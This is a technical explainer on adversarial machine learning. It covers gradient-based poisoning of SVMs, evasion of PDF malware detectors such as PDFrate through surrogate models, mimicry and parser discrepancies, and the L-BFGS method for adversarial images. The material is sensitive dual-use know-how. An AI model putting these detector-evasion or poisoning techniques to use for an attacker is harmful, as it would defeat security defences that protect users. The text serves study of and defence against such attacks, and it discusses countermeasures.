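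Gradient ascent would therefore get stuck on this data. A mislabelled copy of either positive point starts on the flat stretch. The gradient there is zero, so the attack would never move the point to 4, where it would ruin the classifier. This problem is less likely with digits. With one feature, two margin support vectors fix both w and b, but a linear SVM on digits has 785 parameters, too many for 101 training points to fix.

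### Tiny steps and incremental retraining

When the planted point reaches x_c = 10/3, the dual variables of the clean points at −1 and 2 both reach the cap of C = 1, and these points become error support vectors. The cap limits the planted point's influence, but it also prevents the clean points from offsetting that influence any further. Between x_c = 10/3 and x_c = 4, w = 4 − x_c, so moving the planted point further right lowers w until it reaches 0.

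The derivative changes abruptly at 10/3 because two points have changed category. The formula above assumes that every point stays in its category, whether margin support vector, error support vector or reserve point. Finding the longest step that keeps all the categories unchanged is difficult in general. Trying several step lengths, as many optimisers do, could require a lot of computation for retraining. Biggio and colleagues used a small fixed step and retrained after each one, so that the categories were up to date before they computed the next gradient.

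They retrained the SVM with a method that Cauwenberghs and Poggio published in 2001 in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, which adds one training point without starting again. The new point's dual variable starts at 0 and rises gradually, while b and the dual variables of the margin support vectors adjust to keep the KKT conditions true. Cauwenberghs and Poggio called these changes "adiabatic", a physics term for a change slow enough that a system stays in equilibrium. At each stage, the method calculates how far the new variable can rise before some point changes category, raises it by that amount, and updates the categories. It stops when the new point reaches the margin or its dual variable reaches C.

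In the example, adding the planted negative at 2 takes three stages:

1. While α_c rises from 0 to 1/3, the points at −1 and 1 absorb the change and the boundary stays at 0. The point at 1 then reaches the cap.
2. While α_c rises from 1/3 to 4/9, only the point at −1 is on the margin, and the boundary moves from 0 to 0.5. The clean point at 2 then joins the margin.
3. While α_c rises from 4/9 to 1, the clean point at 2 absorbs the whole change and the boundary stays at 0.5.

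The whole shift thus happens within a ninth of the range of α_c. The procedure also works in reverse, and Cauwenberghs and Poggio used it to remove training points one at a time and check whether the remaining data would classify each removed point correctly. The poisoning attack uses the same equations, but changes the planted point's position instead of its dual variable.

The method has no system of equations to solve when no margin support vectors are left. In the example, this happens when the planted point is between 10/3 and 4. With the point at 3.5, w is 0.5, but any b from −0.5 to 0 gives the same value of the training objective, so the boundary can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Laskov, Gehl and colleagues analysed this case in *Incremental Support Vector Learning* (2006), six years before Laskov co-wrote the poisoning paper. Their solution was to shift b until some point reaches the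 margin. They also found that the work in each stage grows with the square of the number of training examples, and they reorganised the computation to make training 5 to 20 times faster.

### Kernels, and a limit on the planted point

A kernel SVM's boundary is flat only in a feature space that nobody computes explicitly. An attacker who finds a good position for the planted point in that space still needs an actual input that maps to it, and there may not be one. Earlier attacks on kernel methods, including Kloft and Laskov's attack on anomaly detectors, had this drawback.

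In the 2012 derivation, x_c enters the gradient only through the kernel values, so the attacker can differentiate the kernel with respect to the input and stay in the input space. For the linear kernel, the derivative of k(xᵢ, x_c) with respect to x_c is xᵢ. For the RBF kernel exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x_c‖²), it is 2γ k(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c), which points towards xᵢ and fades at large distances. The same method works for any differentiable kernel.

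The choice of kernel affects how far an attacker can usefully move the planted point. An RBF kernel value is never more than 1, so the planted point adds at most C to the size of any score, and almost nothing to the scores of distant points. The most harmful positions therefore tend to lie near the data. A linear kernel has no such limit. Biggio and colleagues describe its error surface as unbounded and stop the attack when the point moves too far from the training data.

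The loss can't grow forever. An SVM with w = 0 and b = 0 has a training objective of C per point, and the trained SVM can't exceed that, which limits the length of w. In the example, moving the planted point beyond 4 does no more harm. But the loss may peak far from the data, and gradient ascent could make a pixel 40 times as bright as white. The 2014 version of the attack therefore keeps every feature between a lower and an upper limit.

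### The algorithm

With these pieces in place, the attack on an SVM runs as follows:

1. Train the SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy an example of the class under attack and give it the other label. This is the starting position of the planted point.
3. Retrain with the planted point included, starting from the clean solution.
4. Compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the planted point, and scale it to length 1.
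5. Move the planted point a small fixed distance in that direction. If it leaves the permitted range, put it back on the edge.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the validation loss rises by less than a set threshold.

The attack must start from a point that the SVM misclassifies by a large distance. If the point starts too close to the region the SVM assigns to its new label, it may move past the margin on the correct side and become a reserve point, with α_c equal to zero. The attack then stops because the whole gradient is a multiple of α_c.

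To plant several points, Biggio and colleagues repeated the procedure greedily, optimising each point in turn. This may miss combinations of points that do more harm together, and the team left joint optimisation for later work.

### The test on two Gaussian clouds

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack in two dimensions, where they could check its results against the true answer. They drew the two classes from Gaussian distributions centred at −1.5 and 1.5 on the horizontal axis, each with a variance of 0.6 in both directions. The classes overlap slightly, so even the best possible classifier would get about 2.6% of new points wrong. Each class had 25 training points and 500 validation points.

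The planted point began as a random positive example with its label flipped. To check its final position, the researchers also placed a negative point at every location on a grid, retrained the SVM each time and recorded the damage. The map had several peaks and valleys, so gradient ascent was not guaranteed to find the highest peak. With the linear kernel and coordinates restricted to the range −4 to 4, the point moved to a corner of the permitted square. With the RBF kernel, it stopped at a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which also had the highest classification error in the area.

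The maps also showed that the hinge loss and the error rate rose in much the same places. This mattered because the attack maximises the hinge loss, while a victim would notice the error rate.

### The handwritten digits

For the main test, the researchers trained linear SVMs with C = 1 on their three pairs of MNIST digits, using 100 images each time. They measured the final error on all of each pair's test data, about 2,000 images. For 7 against 1, the attack started from an image of a 7 labeled "1", and the other two pairs followed the same pattern.

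In the runs where test error rose from 2–5% to 15–20%, the training set already contained the mislabelled but otherwise unaltered digit at the start. The 2–5% is therefore the error after a single random label flip, and changing the digit's pixels caused the rise.

The altered images are still recognisable, but each has picked up traits of the digit it is labelled as. The lower part of the 7 straightens until it resembles a 1, the bottom of the 9 becomes rounder like that of an 8, and a ring of noise around the 4 looks somewhat like a 0. On the digits, an ambiguous image did more damage than a clear one with the wrong label, whereas in the four-point example the planted negative did the most harm far inside the positive region.

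Biggio and colleagues qualified the size of the jump in their 2014 chapter. They had run each single-point attack five times from different starting images and kept the best result. When they planted several points without using restarts, reaching an error of 15–20% took at least 4–6% of the training data, or roughly five images instead of one.

Restarts are a reasonable tactic for an attacker who knows the training data, since they require only more computing time. The single-point figures are therefore a fair estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve, but a typical run does less damage. The comparison with label flips also slightly favors the attack, because an attacker could just as easily try flipping several labels, one at a time, and keep the most harmful flip. The authors did not report how much damage that would do.

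In the runs with several planted images, the average error rose steadily with their share of the training set. The results varied widely between random samples, which the authors attributed to the small training and validation sets. The small samples also limit how far the result generalizes. A single image with pixels between 0 and 1 can contribute only a limited amount to w, however many clean images there are, so one image among 60,000 would presumably matter much less than one among 100. The digit experiments also did not test the RBF kernel.

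The hinge loss keeps rising as a point gets further onto the wrong side of the boundary, which is why the SVM in the example misclassifies two genuine positives to fit the one planted negative. As a possible defence, Biggio and colleagues suggested studying losses that level off, such as the ramp loss, which limit how much any single point can add to the total loss. However, training would then no longer be a convex problem, and the learner could get stuck in a poor solution.

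### How close the attack comes to the best one

Gradient ascent finds a locally optimal position for the planted point, and the need for restarts suggests that some local maxima are much more harmful than others. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) explicitly formulated poisoning as a bilevel problem for a broad family of learners and noted that such problems are NP-hard in general. They criticised the 2012 method for changing one point at a time.

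Mei and Zhu's solution nevertheless uses the same central step as the 2012 paper. If the learner's training problem is convex and well behaved, one can replace it with its KKT conditions and differentiate those to find how the trained model changes with the data. The 2012 paper did this for one planted point and an SVM. Mei and Zhu did it for many points at once, and also covered logistic and linear regression.

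They also gave the attacker a different goal, to steer the model towards chosen weights while changing the data as little as possible. In one test they altered the features of 1,600 wines so that an SVM trained on them would predict quality almost entirely from alcohol content. Their attack required a total change of 370 on their measure of effort, compared with 515 for a simpler method that altered each wine separately.

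Retraining at every step takes more computation as models grow, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh and colleagues (2018) first used quick heuristics to choose the parameters they wanted the victim model to learn, then searched for planted data that would make those parameters optimal. Purely heuristic attacks are also attractive because the full bilevel problem is hard to solve, according to *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025).

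By 2026, damaging attacks on small models were easy to compute, but proving that any of them was the best possible was still hard. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) attacked logistic regression on eight data sets. Logistic regression is easier to analyse than an SVM because its loss is smooth and no points change category. A local search took less than a second on average for seven of the data sets. Adding planted points equal to 5% of the training data lowered test accuracy by 26 percentage points on a spam data set, but by only 1.4 on one for breast cancer diagnosis. Within an hour of computing per problem, their reformulation gave much tighter limits on how much worse an attack could get than the standard formulation did, but certifying the best attack was still difficult.

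Researchers now also use poisoning to test general optimisation methods. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker alters the target values of a regression problem with 100 training points. Changing those values by at most 3% of their overall size more than doubled the validation error.

### What the attacker has to know and control

In 2012 Biggio and colleagues suggested that an attacker without the victim's training data could use a surrogate set, but they did not test this. In 2014 they described an attacker who captures network packets to train a copy of an intrusion detector, and left the experiment for future work. So neither publication shows how much of the damage would remain if the attacker used surrogate data.

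The four-point example suggests that an attack can do less damage than planned when the attacker's data differ from the victim's. Suppose the attacker plans with the points −2, −1, 1 and 2, and plants a negative at 4, expecting the SVM to classify everything as negative. If the victim's last point is at 3 instead of 2, retraining gives w = 0.5 and b = −0.5. The boundary moves to 1, which is still harmful, but the SVM doesn't classify everything as negative. With only four points, each one matters far more than it would in a realistic training set.

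Control of the label is a more serious requirement, because the attack begins with a 7 that the training set lists as a 1. A person checking the labels would probably correct an obvious 7, although the final, blurred image might be harder to judge. In spam filtering, the recipient chooses the label, not the spammer. The authors concluded that a practical attack would have to find points that damage the classifier and that the labeller would still give the attacker's desired label. Their earlier paper, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), studied wrong labels alone and proposed a correction to the kernel matrix as a defence.

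Bad labels get into training data more easily in some settings. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) gives the example of a malicious user who supplies wrong feedback to a system that learns from it. It also mentions malware collections, which come from deliberately vulnerable computers called honeypots or from online services such as VirusTotal, where labelling errors are common. Because anything that reaches a honeypot is likely to count as malicious, an attacker may be able to use one to get a harmless file labelled as malware, but not to get malware labelled as harmless.

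The last difficulty is turning the optimised feature values back into a real object. This is trivial for an image of a digit, because its features are its pixels. A spam filter may count words, discard some and rescale the remaining counts, so the attacker would have to write an email that produces exactly the desired values after these steps. Biggio and colleagues left the problem open. For evasion, their 2014 chapter suggests modifying the real object at every step so that its features come as close as possible to the values given by the gradient step, and a poisoner could try the same. In 2026, Costa and colleagues let whole-number features take fractional values, so some of their planted points could not exist as real records. The best attack with fractional values allowed does at least as much damage to the training loss as any attack with real records could.

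## Evading a trained classifier by following its gradient

By 2010 researchers knew how to evade linear classifiers, and more people were coming to believe that nonlinear ones would be much harder to fool. In 2013 an experiment with malicious PDF files seemed to confirm this.

### A nonlinear SVM that seemed almost impossible to evade

*Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) presented a detector that classifies PDF files only by their structure, not their contents. A PDF file is a hierarchy of linked objects, and the detector records which paths through that hierarchy occur in the file. Malicious files, for example, often have a path to a script that runs as soon as someone opens the document. One version of the detector was an SVM with an RBF kernel.

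To test it, Šrndić and Laskov assumed that an attacker could add content to a malicious file but not remove any, because removing objects might break the exploit. They picked the benign file that the SVM classified most confidently as benign and copied all its features into the feature vectors of 5,000 malicious files. The SVM then missed 30 of the malicious files, up from 28. They reported this increase as a success rate of 0.025%, although 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same change cut a linear SVM's detection accuracy to about 50%.

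Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation, but concluded that the robustness "must be rooted in its nonlinear transformation". They also suggested that, in general, the easier a classifier is to interpret, the easier it is to evade.

However, their disguise suited a linear target much better. In a linear model, adding a feature with a negative weight lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the file contains. An RBF score depends on the distances to the training examples. A file with all the features of both a malicious file and a benign one may be far from both classes, and its score is then close to the constant b, which may well be on the malicious side. The test therefore showed only that one disguise failed. The attacker had used the SVM's score function just to choose which benign file to copy.

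Biggio and Roli recall that this result made them ask what would happen if someone designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier. The gradient of the score shows which features matter most at any point, however complicated the underlying transformation. The paper that followed in September 2013 was by Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

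The attacker starts with a malicious input x⁰ and looks for the altered input x that solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Here g is the discriminant function, which is positive for malicious inputs, and d measures how much the attacker has changed the input. The right measure depends on the application. For spam it might be the number of altered words, since a message with too many changes no longer works as an advertisement. A designer can raise the limit d_max step by step in an experiment to see how quickly a classifier's performance falls as the attacker is allowed larger changes.

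An attacker only needs g(x) to drop just below zero, but Biggio and colleagues chose to push it as low as possible. A defender could stop inputs that barely cross the boundary by moving the threshold slightly, though this would cause a few more false alarms, and an input with a very low score would still get through.

The search resembles that of the 2012 poisoning attack, but it needs no retraining because the classifier is fixed. It starts from x⁰, and each round moves the input a fixed distance t against the gradient of the objective. If the move breaks a constraint, the input is projected back onto the edge of the permitted region. The search ends when a round lowers the objective by less than a small amount ε.

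The stopping rule in the published algorithm subtracts in the wrong order, so an attack that followed it literally would end after the first successful step.

The projection can enforce other constraints besides the distance limit. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and an attacker who can only add to a sample must keep every feature at or above its original value. If the features are whole numbers, a gradient step usually lands between permitted values, so the attacker picks the permitted change that best matches the direction of descent. The attacker skips that change if it would overshoot and raise the objective.

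Biggio and colleagues chose plain gradient descent, but named Newton's method, BFGS and L-BFGS as other suitable optimisers. Any of these methods can get stuck in a local minimum when g isn't convex.

### The gradient for three kinds of classifier

For a linear classifier, the gradient is the weight vector w everywhere, so the attack changes the features with the largest weights until they reach their limits. Spammers' good-word attacks had worked in much the same way.

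For an SVM with an RBF kernel, the gradient is

∇g(x) = 2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x).

Each training point adds a vector to the gradient, pointing from x towards the point if it is malicious and away from it if it is legitimate (yᵢ = −1). A step against the gradient therefore moves x towards nearby legitimate examples and away from nearby malicious ones.

The neural networks in the 2013 paper had one hidden layer. Hidden unit k computes δₖ = σ(vₖ·x + bₖ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is g = σ(h), with h = Σₖ wₖ δₖ + b. By the chain rule, the slope of g along feature i is

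∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ.

The idea of moving an input along the gradient of a kernel classifier came from medical imaging. In *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* (2002), Golland trained an RBF classifier to tell the hippocampus shapes of schizophrenia patients from those of healthy people. Medical researchers could not tell from the classifier alone how the shapes differed, so Golland looked for the small change that would make a given shape look more like those of the other group while changing as little else as possible.

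This "discriminative direction" is easiest to define in the kernel's feature space, where the score depends only on an input's position along w. The ideal change moves the input's image exactly along w, but there may be no real input that does this. Golland therefore chose the change with the least movement perpendicular to w. With an RBF kernel, all tiny steps of equal length in the input space produce movements of equal length in the feature space, so the step with the least perpendicular movement is the one with the most movement along w, which is a step along the gradient. The same is true of linear kernels, but polynomial kernels generally require finding an eigenvector of a matrix at every point. Biggio and colleagues used the gradient for any differentiable classifier, since an attacker wants a low score and doesn't need the change to be interpretable.

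### Descent into empty regions, and the mimicry term

Lowering a malicious score is not always the same as approaching legitimate data. For a simplified example, take one feature and the score

g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 4)²) + b,

which corresponds to a malicious training point at 0 and a legitimate one at 4. Let b = 0.1. From a malicious input at 0.5, gradient descent moves right, crosses the boundary at about 2.5 and ends near 4. From an input at −0.5, it moves left, away from both training points. The score falls from 0.88 towards 0.1 but never becomes negative, so the attack fails.

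If b were −0.1, the second input would succeed at about −1.5, in a region with no training data. Training does little to determine the score there, and a classifier trained on a slightly different sample might have a b of the opposite sign. An attacker who computes the attack on a surrogate therefore can't be confident that it will work on the target.

To steer the attack towards legitimate data, Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective:

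F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n legitimate examples that the attacker has collected. The sum is a kernel density estimate, which is large where many legitimate examples lie close together. The bandwidth h (a different quantity from the h inside the neural network) sets how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. They called it the mimicry component, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic.

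In the one-feature example, the legitimate point at 4, with h = 2 and λ = 15, is just enough to reverse the direction of the input that starts at −0.5. The input now moves right and evades the classifier at about 2.5, but its score first rises from 0.88 to 1.1 as it passes the malicious point at 0. When b is −0.1, plain descent would also have worked, and moving right instead roughly doubles the change the attacker has to make, from 1 to 2.

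The term thus makes evasion more likely but requires more modifications. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues add that it can make the attack miss inputs in empty regions that would have evaded detection. This matters most when d_max is too small for the attacker to reach the legitimate data. How much the term helps depends on the shape of the boundary. An attacker can escape in any direction if the classifier encloses the malicious class and calls everything else legitimate, but has to imitate the legitimate class if the classifier encloses that class instead.

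### Turning a 3 into a "7"

Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on MNIST digits. They trained a linear SVM with C = 1 on 100 images to tell 3s, treated as the malicious class, from 7s. The attacker knew the SVM completely. Each step changed the image by a total of 10 grey levels, with each pixel ranging from 0 to 255. The total change was limited to 5,000 grey levels, or about 6 per pixel if spread evenly over the image's 784 pixels.

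Without the mimicry term, the score fell quickly and the SVM soon classified the image as a 7. Even after 500 steps, the image looked only slightly like a 7. With the mimicry term weighted at λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. Gradient descent alone evaded this SVM easily, so the mimicry term only made the attack less efficient.

*AdversariaLib* (Corona, Biggio and Maiorca, 2016) describes a software library that reproduces this attack and notes that the altered 3s evade the SVM "without resembling a 7 at all". The attack only needs an image whose weighted sum, as computed by the SVM, falls on the 7 side of the threshold, and many such images don't look like a 7 to a person.

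The digit classifier attacked in the 2013 paper was linear, so the paper's only evidence about nonlinear classifiers comes from its experiment with PDF files. Biggio and Roli nevertheless later described these digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms.

### Adding keywords to malicious PDF files

PDF files were a natural test case. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019), PDFs were the most dangerous type of document for spreading malware between 2010 and 2014, and researchers had built many detectors for them. Keywords such as /JavaScript or /OpenAction indicate what each object in the file does. Adding keywords is easy because the format lets anyone append new objects to the end of a file without rebuilding the rest, but removing an object can corrupt the file.

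Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware archive, and 500 benign ones from the web. They split the files at random into training and test sets of 500 each, and repeated this five times. The features were the counts of about 100 keywords, with each count capped at 100. The attacker could raise these counts by up to 50 in total but could not lower them. To compare classifiers fairly, they set each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files, then measured the share of malicious files it missed.

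Linear SVMs missed almost every malicious file once the attacker had added 5 to 10 keywords, whatever the value of C. In most cases the attack kept adding /Linearized, a keyword that occurs mainly in legitimate files. Evading SVMs with an RBF kernel took somewhat more keywords, but their misses rose in a similar way. A nonlinear transformation did not protect the classifier, contrary to earlier belief, at least for these features and this amount of data.

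With λ = 500, the mimicry term made the attack on linear SVMs less successful, because the detour used up part of the permitted changes. But it made evasion much more likely against an RBF SVM with γ = 1, because descent without the term had often ended in local minima where the SVM still classified the file as malicious.

The researchers then tested an attacker with limited knowledge, who trained a surrogate classifier on only 100 other files that the target had labelled. Attacks computed on this surrogate succeeded against the target almost as often as attacks with perfect knowledge. Training the surrogate on the files' true labels gave similar results, because the target classified nearly all of them correctly. An attacker therefore wouldn't have needed to query the target.

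The surrogate experiment still favoured the attacker. The 100 files came from the same collection as the target's training data, and the attacker knew the type of classifier and all the features. The researchers also worked with keyword counts and argued that producing a file to match them would be straightforward. This is plausible, since inserting comments raises the /Comment count, but many detectors use features that are harder to control.

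### Why neural networks looked robust

Under plain gradient descent, neural networks missed far fewer malicious files than either kind of SVM. But the attack mostly failed against them for a reason that had little to do with security, so these results alone were not a good reason to choose a neural network as a detector.

The slope of the network's output contains the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 at h = 0. At h = 10, where the network rates a file as almost certainly malicious, g is about 0.99995 and the factor is only 0.000045. The score is nearly flat there, so a step barely lowers it, and the stopping rule ends the attack. Biggio and colleagues found that the descent couldn't begin for many malicious files.

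A classifier's score can be flat even when the boundary is close. The factor g(1 − g) shrinks every component of the gradient equally, so the direction doesn't change. An attacker could minimise h instead of g, since h ranks inputs in the same order and its gradient lacks this factor. Saturated hidden units can make h flat too, however. Biggio and colleagues used the mimicry term, which still has a slope where the network's output has almost none. With it, many more files got past the networks, whether the attacker had perfect knowledge or only a surrogate. Researchers later called the kind of false robustness that comes from a flat score "gradient masking".

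RBF kernels can cause the same problem. Golland had already noted that the gradient becomes very small far from an RBF classifier's boundary, and *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) studied how this depends on γ. They trained two RBF SVMs on the same two-feature data, with γ = 100 and γ = 10,000, and both classified every test point correctly. Gradient descent moved two chosen points to the boundary when γ was 100, but when γ was 10,000 the same points moved away from it or needed many more steps. A large γ makes each training point's influence so local that wide flat regions form between the classes, and the attack gets stuck there.

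In tests on handwritten digits and spam, a small decrease in γ sharply increased the attack's success rate. Han and Rubinstein concluded that a suitable γ can make an SVM more robust to gradient descent without reducing its accuracy. Their conclusion holds for the attack they ran, which had no density term and counted as a success only if it worked within 30 steps. The tests don't show whether a different attack would find evading inputs just as close by, and the 0.025% result had the same weakness.

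With more than two classes, gradient descent can also fail by lowering the scores of the correct class and its closest rival together without changing their order. To avoid this, Han and Rubinstein divided the correct class's score by the rival's and followed the gradient of the ratio.

### An attack on a detector in use

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) applied the gradient attack to PDFrate, a public website that estimated how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. Šrndić and Laskov had only partial information about PDFrate and had to produce real files. PDFrate used 202 features, of which its designers had described 135. Šrndić and Laskov found ways to set 35 of these freely and to increase another 33.

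PDFrate was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each file. Its score was the share of 1,000 trees that voted "malicious". Because such a score changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient. The attackers therefore trained an RBF SVM as a surrogate, ran gradient descent against it with the density term, and submitted the resulting files to PDFrate.

Šrndić and Laskov used a difference in how programs read PDF files to change the features without damaging the exploit. A PDF reader starts at the end of the file, where it finds the location of a table of objects, and then jumps to that table. PDFrate scanned the whole file from start to finish. The PDF reader therefore ignored anything inserted between the table and the end section, but the insertions counted towards PDFrate's features. Šrndić and Laskov ran every altered file through Wepawet, a separate analysis service,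 and confirmed that the exploits still worked.

The attackers couldn't match the optimiser's target values exactly, because many features depend on one another. Adding text to the author field, for instance, also makes the file larger. In one example, the target was a file size of −426,760 bytes and 918 "endobj" markers, and the actual file had 26,782 bytes and 465 markers. The files were still close enough to their targets for the attack to work.

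The attackers used 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data, which should have been especially hard to disguise. Before the attack, all but three scored 100%. An attacker who knew only the features, and trained the surrogate on files from other sources, lowered the median score to about 33%. Training the surrogate on PDFrate's data instead lowered the median to 29%. In both cases, PDFrate would have classified at least three quarters of the files as benign at a threshold of 50%.

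The surrogate SVM trained on other files was a poor copy of PDFrate. It classified only 61% of PDFrate's training data correctly, and even before the attack it misclassified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as benign. Attacks computed on it still partly transferred to PDFrate. They moved every file far into the surrogate's benign region, but PDFrate's scores fell only part of the way toward benign.

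Šrndić and Laskov also tried simple mimicry, copying the features of a benign file as they had in 2013. This time it worked nearly as well as the gradient attack. The median score was 42% when the attacker knew only the features, and 28% when the attacker also had PDFrate's training data and algorithm. They now tried 30 benign files for each malicious one and kept the result that did best against a local classifier. They could also overwrite some features, whereas in 2013 they had only added them. Knowing the features helped the attacker more than any other information. Šrndić and Laskov concluded that designers would have to keep a critical part of the features secret or choose features that are inherently harder to manipulate.

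A defender who knows about the trick could look for the inserted content, which is easy to spot. A more general defence is to train on attacked files. Biggio and colleagues had suggested this in 2013, along with penalising classifiers that label empty regions as legitimate. They expected either measure to cause more false alarms. PDFrate's designers, Smutz and Stavrou, had proposed altering some of the malicious training files as they expected an attacker would.

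Šrndić and Laskov tested this defence on a local copy of PDFrate. It worked well against the attack the defender had prepared for, which gave a few important features random values typical of benign files, but the retrained classifier's accuracy fell below 10% against the mimicry attack. Training on mimicry files restored its resistance to mimicry, so each round of training protected only against the kind of attack it included.

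Later attackers used neither gradients nor surrogates. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, made random changes to malicious PDF files and searched for variants that kept their malicious behaviour but that the detector classified as benign. They attacked two detectors, PDFrate and Hidost, and for each found evading variants of all 500 malicious files they started with. According to Šrndić's doctoral thesis, Hidost generalises the structural features of the 2013 system.

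## How the L-BFGS method finds the nearest misclassified image

In their evasion attack, Biggio and colleagues limited how much an attacker could change an input and pushed the classifier's score as low as possible within that limit. Szegedy and colleagues instead chose a wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest change to the image that would make the network output that label.

### The smallest change that produces a chosen label

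Let x be an image whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), f(x) the label the network gives it, and l the label the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i.

Here ‖r‖ is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The limits on the pixel values are called box constraints.

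The solution is the nearest image with label l, so to find the nearest misclassified image, an attacker has to solve the problem for every wrong label and keep the smallest change. A handwritten digit requires solving 9 problems, and an ImageNet photograph requires 999. Tabacof and Valle (2015) reproduced the attack in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* and found that this took too much computation for ImageNet, so they picked the target labels at random.

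The condition on the label makes the problem hard because a label has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call this condition "highly non-linear". Trying every image is infeasible, since there are about 10²³⁶ possible images even for a 784-pixel digit in which each pixel is either black or white.

Tabacof and Valle point out that the problem isn't convex even for a linear classifier, so a search can get stuck in a local minimum. This is because they accept any wrong label, and although the images that a linear classifier puts in one class form a convex region, the images outside it usually don't when there are three or more classes. If the attacker insists on one particular label, the problem is convex for a linear classifier. For a deep network, both versions are generally non-convex.

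### Putting a price on the change

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with the same limits on the pixels.

The attacker computes the loss as if l were the correct label. Szegedy and colleagues left the choice of loss open, but the usual choice is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to label l. Backpropagation computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels. The positive number c sets the penalty for changing the image, and the attacker solves the problem for several values of c to find one that produces label l with a small change.

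An example with one pixel shows how this works. Suppose the pixel is at 0.3 and the network gives the target label a probability of 1/(1 + e^−(4x − 2)). This probability is 31% at first and reaches 50% when the pixel is at 0.5, so the smallest successful change is 0.2. For a positive change r, the attacker minimises

cr + ln(1 + e^(0.8 − 4r)).

The slope of this expression is c − 4(1 − p), which is zero when p = 1 − c/4. Solving for r gives r = (0.8 + ln(4/c − 1))/4, unless the pixel reaches 1 first.

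| c | Change r | New pixel value | Target probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 | 88% | Works, but the pixel has hit its limit |
| 0.5 | 0.686 | 0.986 | 87.5% | Works |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.775 | 75% | Works |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% | Exactly on the boundary |
| 2.5 | 0.072 | 0.372 | 37.5% | Fails |

Without the limit, c = 0.1 would produce a pixel value of about 1.42, well beyond white. If c is above 2.76, any change adds more to the distance penalty than it removes from the loss, so the pixel stays at 0.3.

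Low values of c overshoot because the cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has flipped. In the example, it is 0.69 at the boundary and still 0.13 when the pixel is white. When c is low, the penalty for changing the image is small, so the optimiser goes on making the network more confident in the wrong label. Liang and Samavi (2021), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, write that the loss is zero exactly when the image has the target label, but this is not true of cross-entropy.

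### Which c gives the smallest change

In the table, the smallest successful change comes from the largest c that works. The same holds for any loss, provided the optimiser finds the true minimum each time. Suppose r₁ is the best change at price c₁, r₂ is the best change at a higher price c₂, and L₁ and L₂ are the losses that go with them. Then

c₁‖r₁‖ + L₁ ≤ c₁‖r₂‖ + L₂ and c₂‖r₂‖ + L₂ ≤ c₂‖r₁‖ + L₁.

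Adding the two inequalities cancels the losses and leaves (c₂ − c₁)‖r₂‖ ≤ (c₂ − c₁)‖r₁‖. So ‖r₂‖ ≤ ‖r₁‖, and raising c never makes the change larger.

Szegedy and colleagues, however, wrote that they searched for the "minimum c" above zero that produces the target label. Taken literally, this doesn't work, because every positive c up to 2 succeeds in the example, so there is no smallest one. Values near zero also all turn the pixel white, which is the largest change possible. The wording is probably a mistake, since the changes they measured were so small that their program must have used high values of c.

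The wording would be correct if the constant multiplied the loss instead of the size of the change. Tabacof and Valle multiplied the loss by a constant C, which corresponds to 1/c, and looked for the lowest C that works. They started with a very small C and doubled it until the attack succeeded, then repeatedly halved the interval between a value that failed and one that worked. In the one-pixel example, the threshold is C = 0.5. If the doubling reaches 0.3 and then 0.6, the first value fails and the second gives a change of 0.284. Repeated halving leads to C = 0.525, with a change of 0.224, and soon afterwards to C = 0.506, with a change of 0.206. Carlini and Wagner also multiplied the loss by the constant in their own later attack.

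Surveys describe the original search for c differently. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) mentions only a line search over positive values of c. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) correctly describes varying c until the distance is as small as possible, as do Carlini and Wagner. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues still multiply the size of the change by c but raise c until the attack succeeds, which is the wrong direction. In the example, this procedure would stop immediately with a white pixel if it began at c = 0.1 and would never succeed if it began at 2.5.

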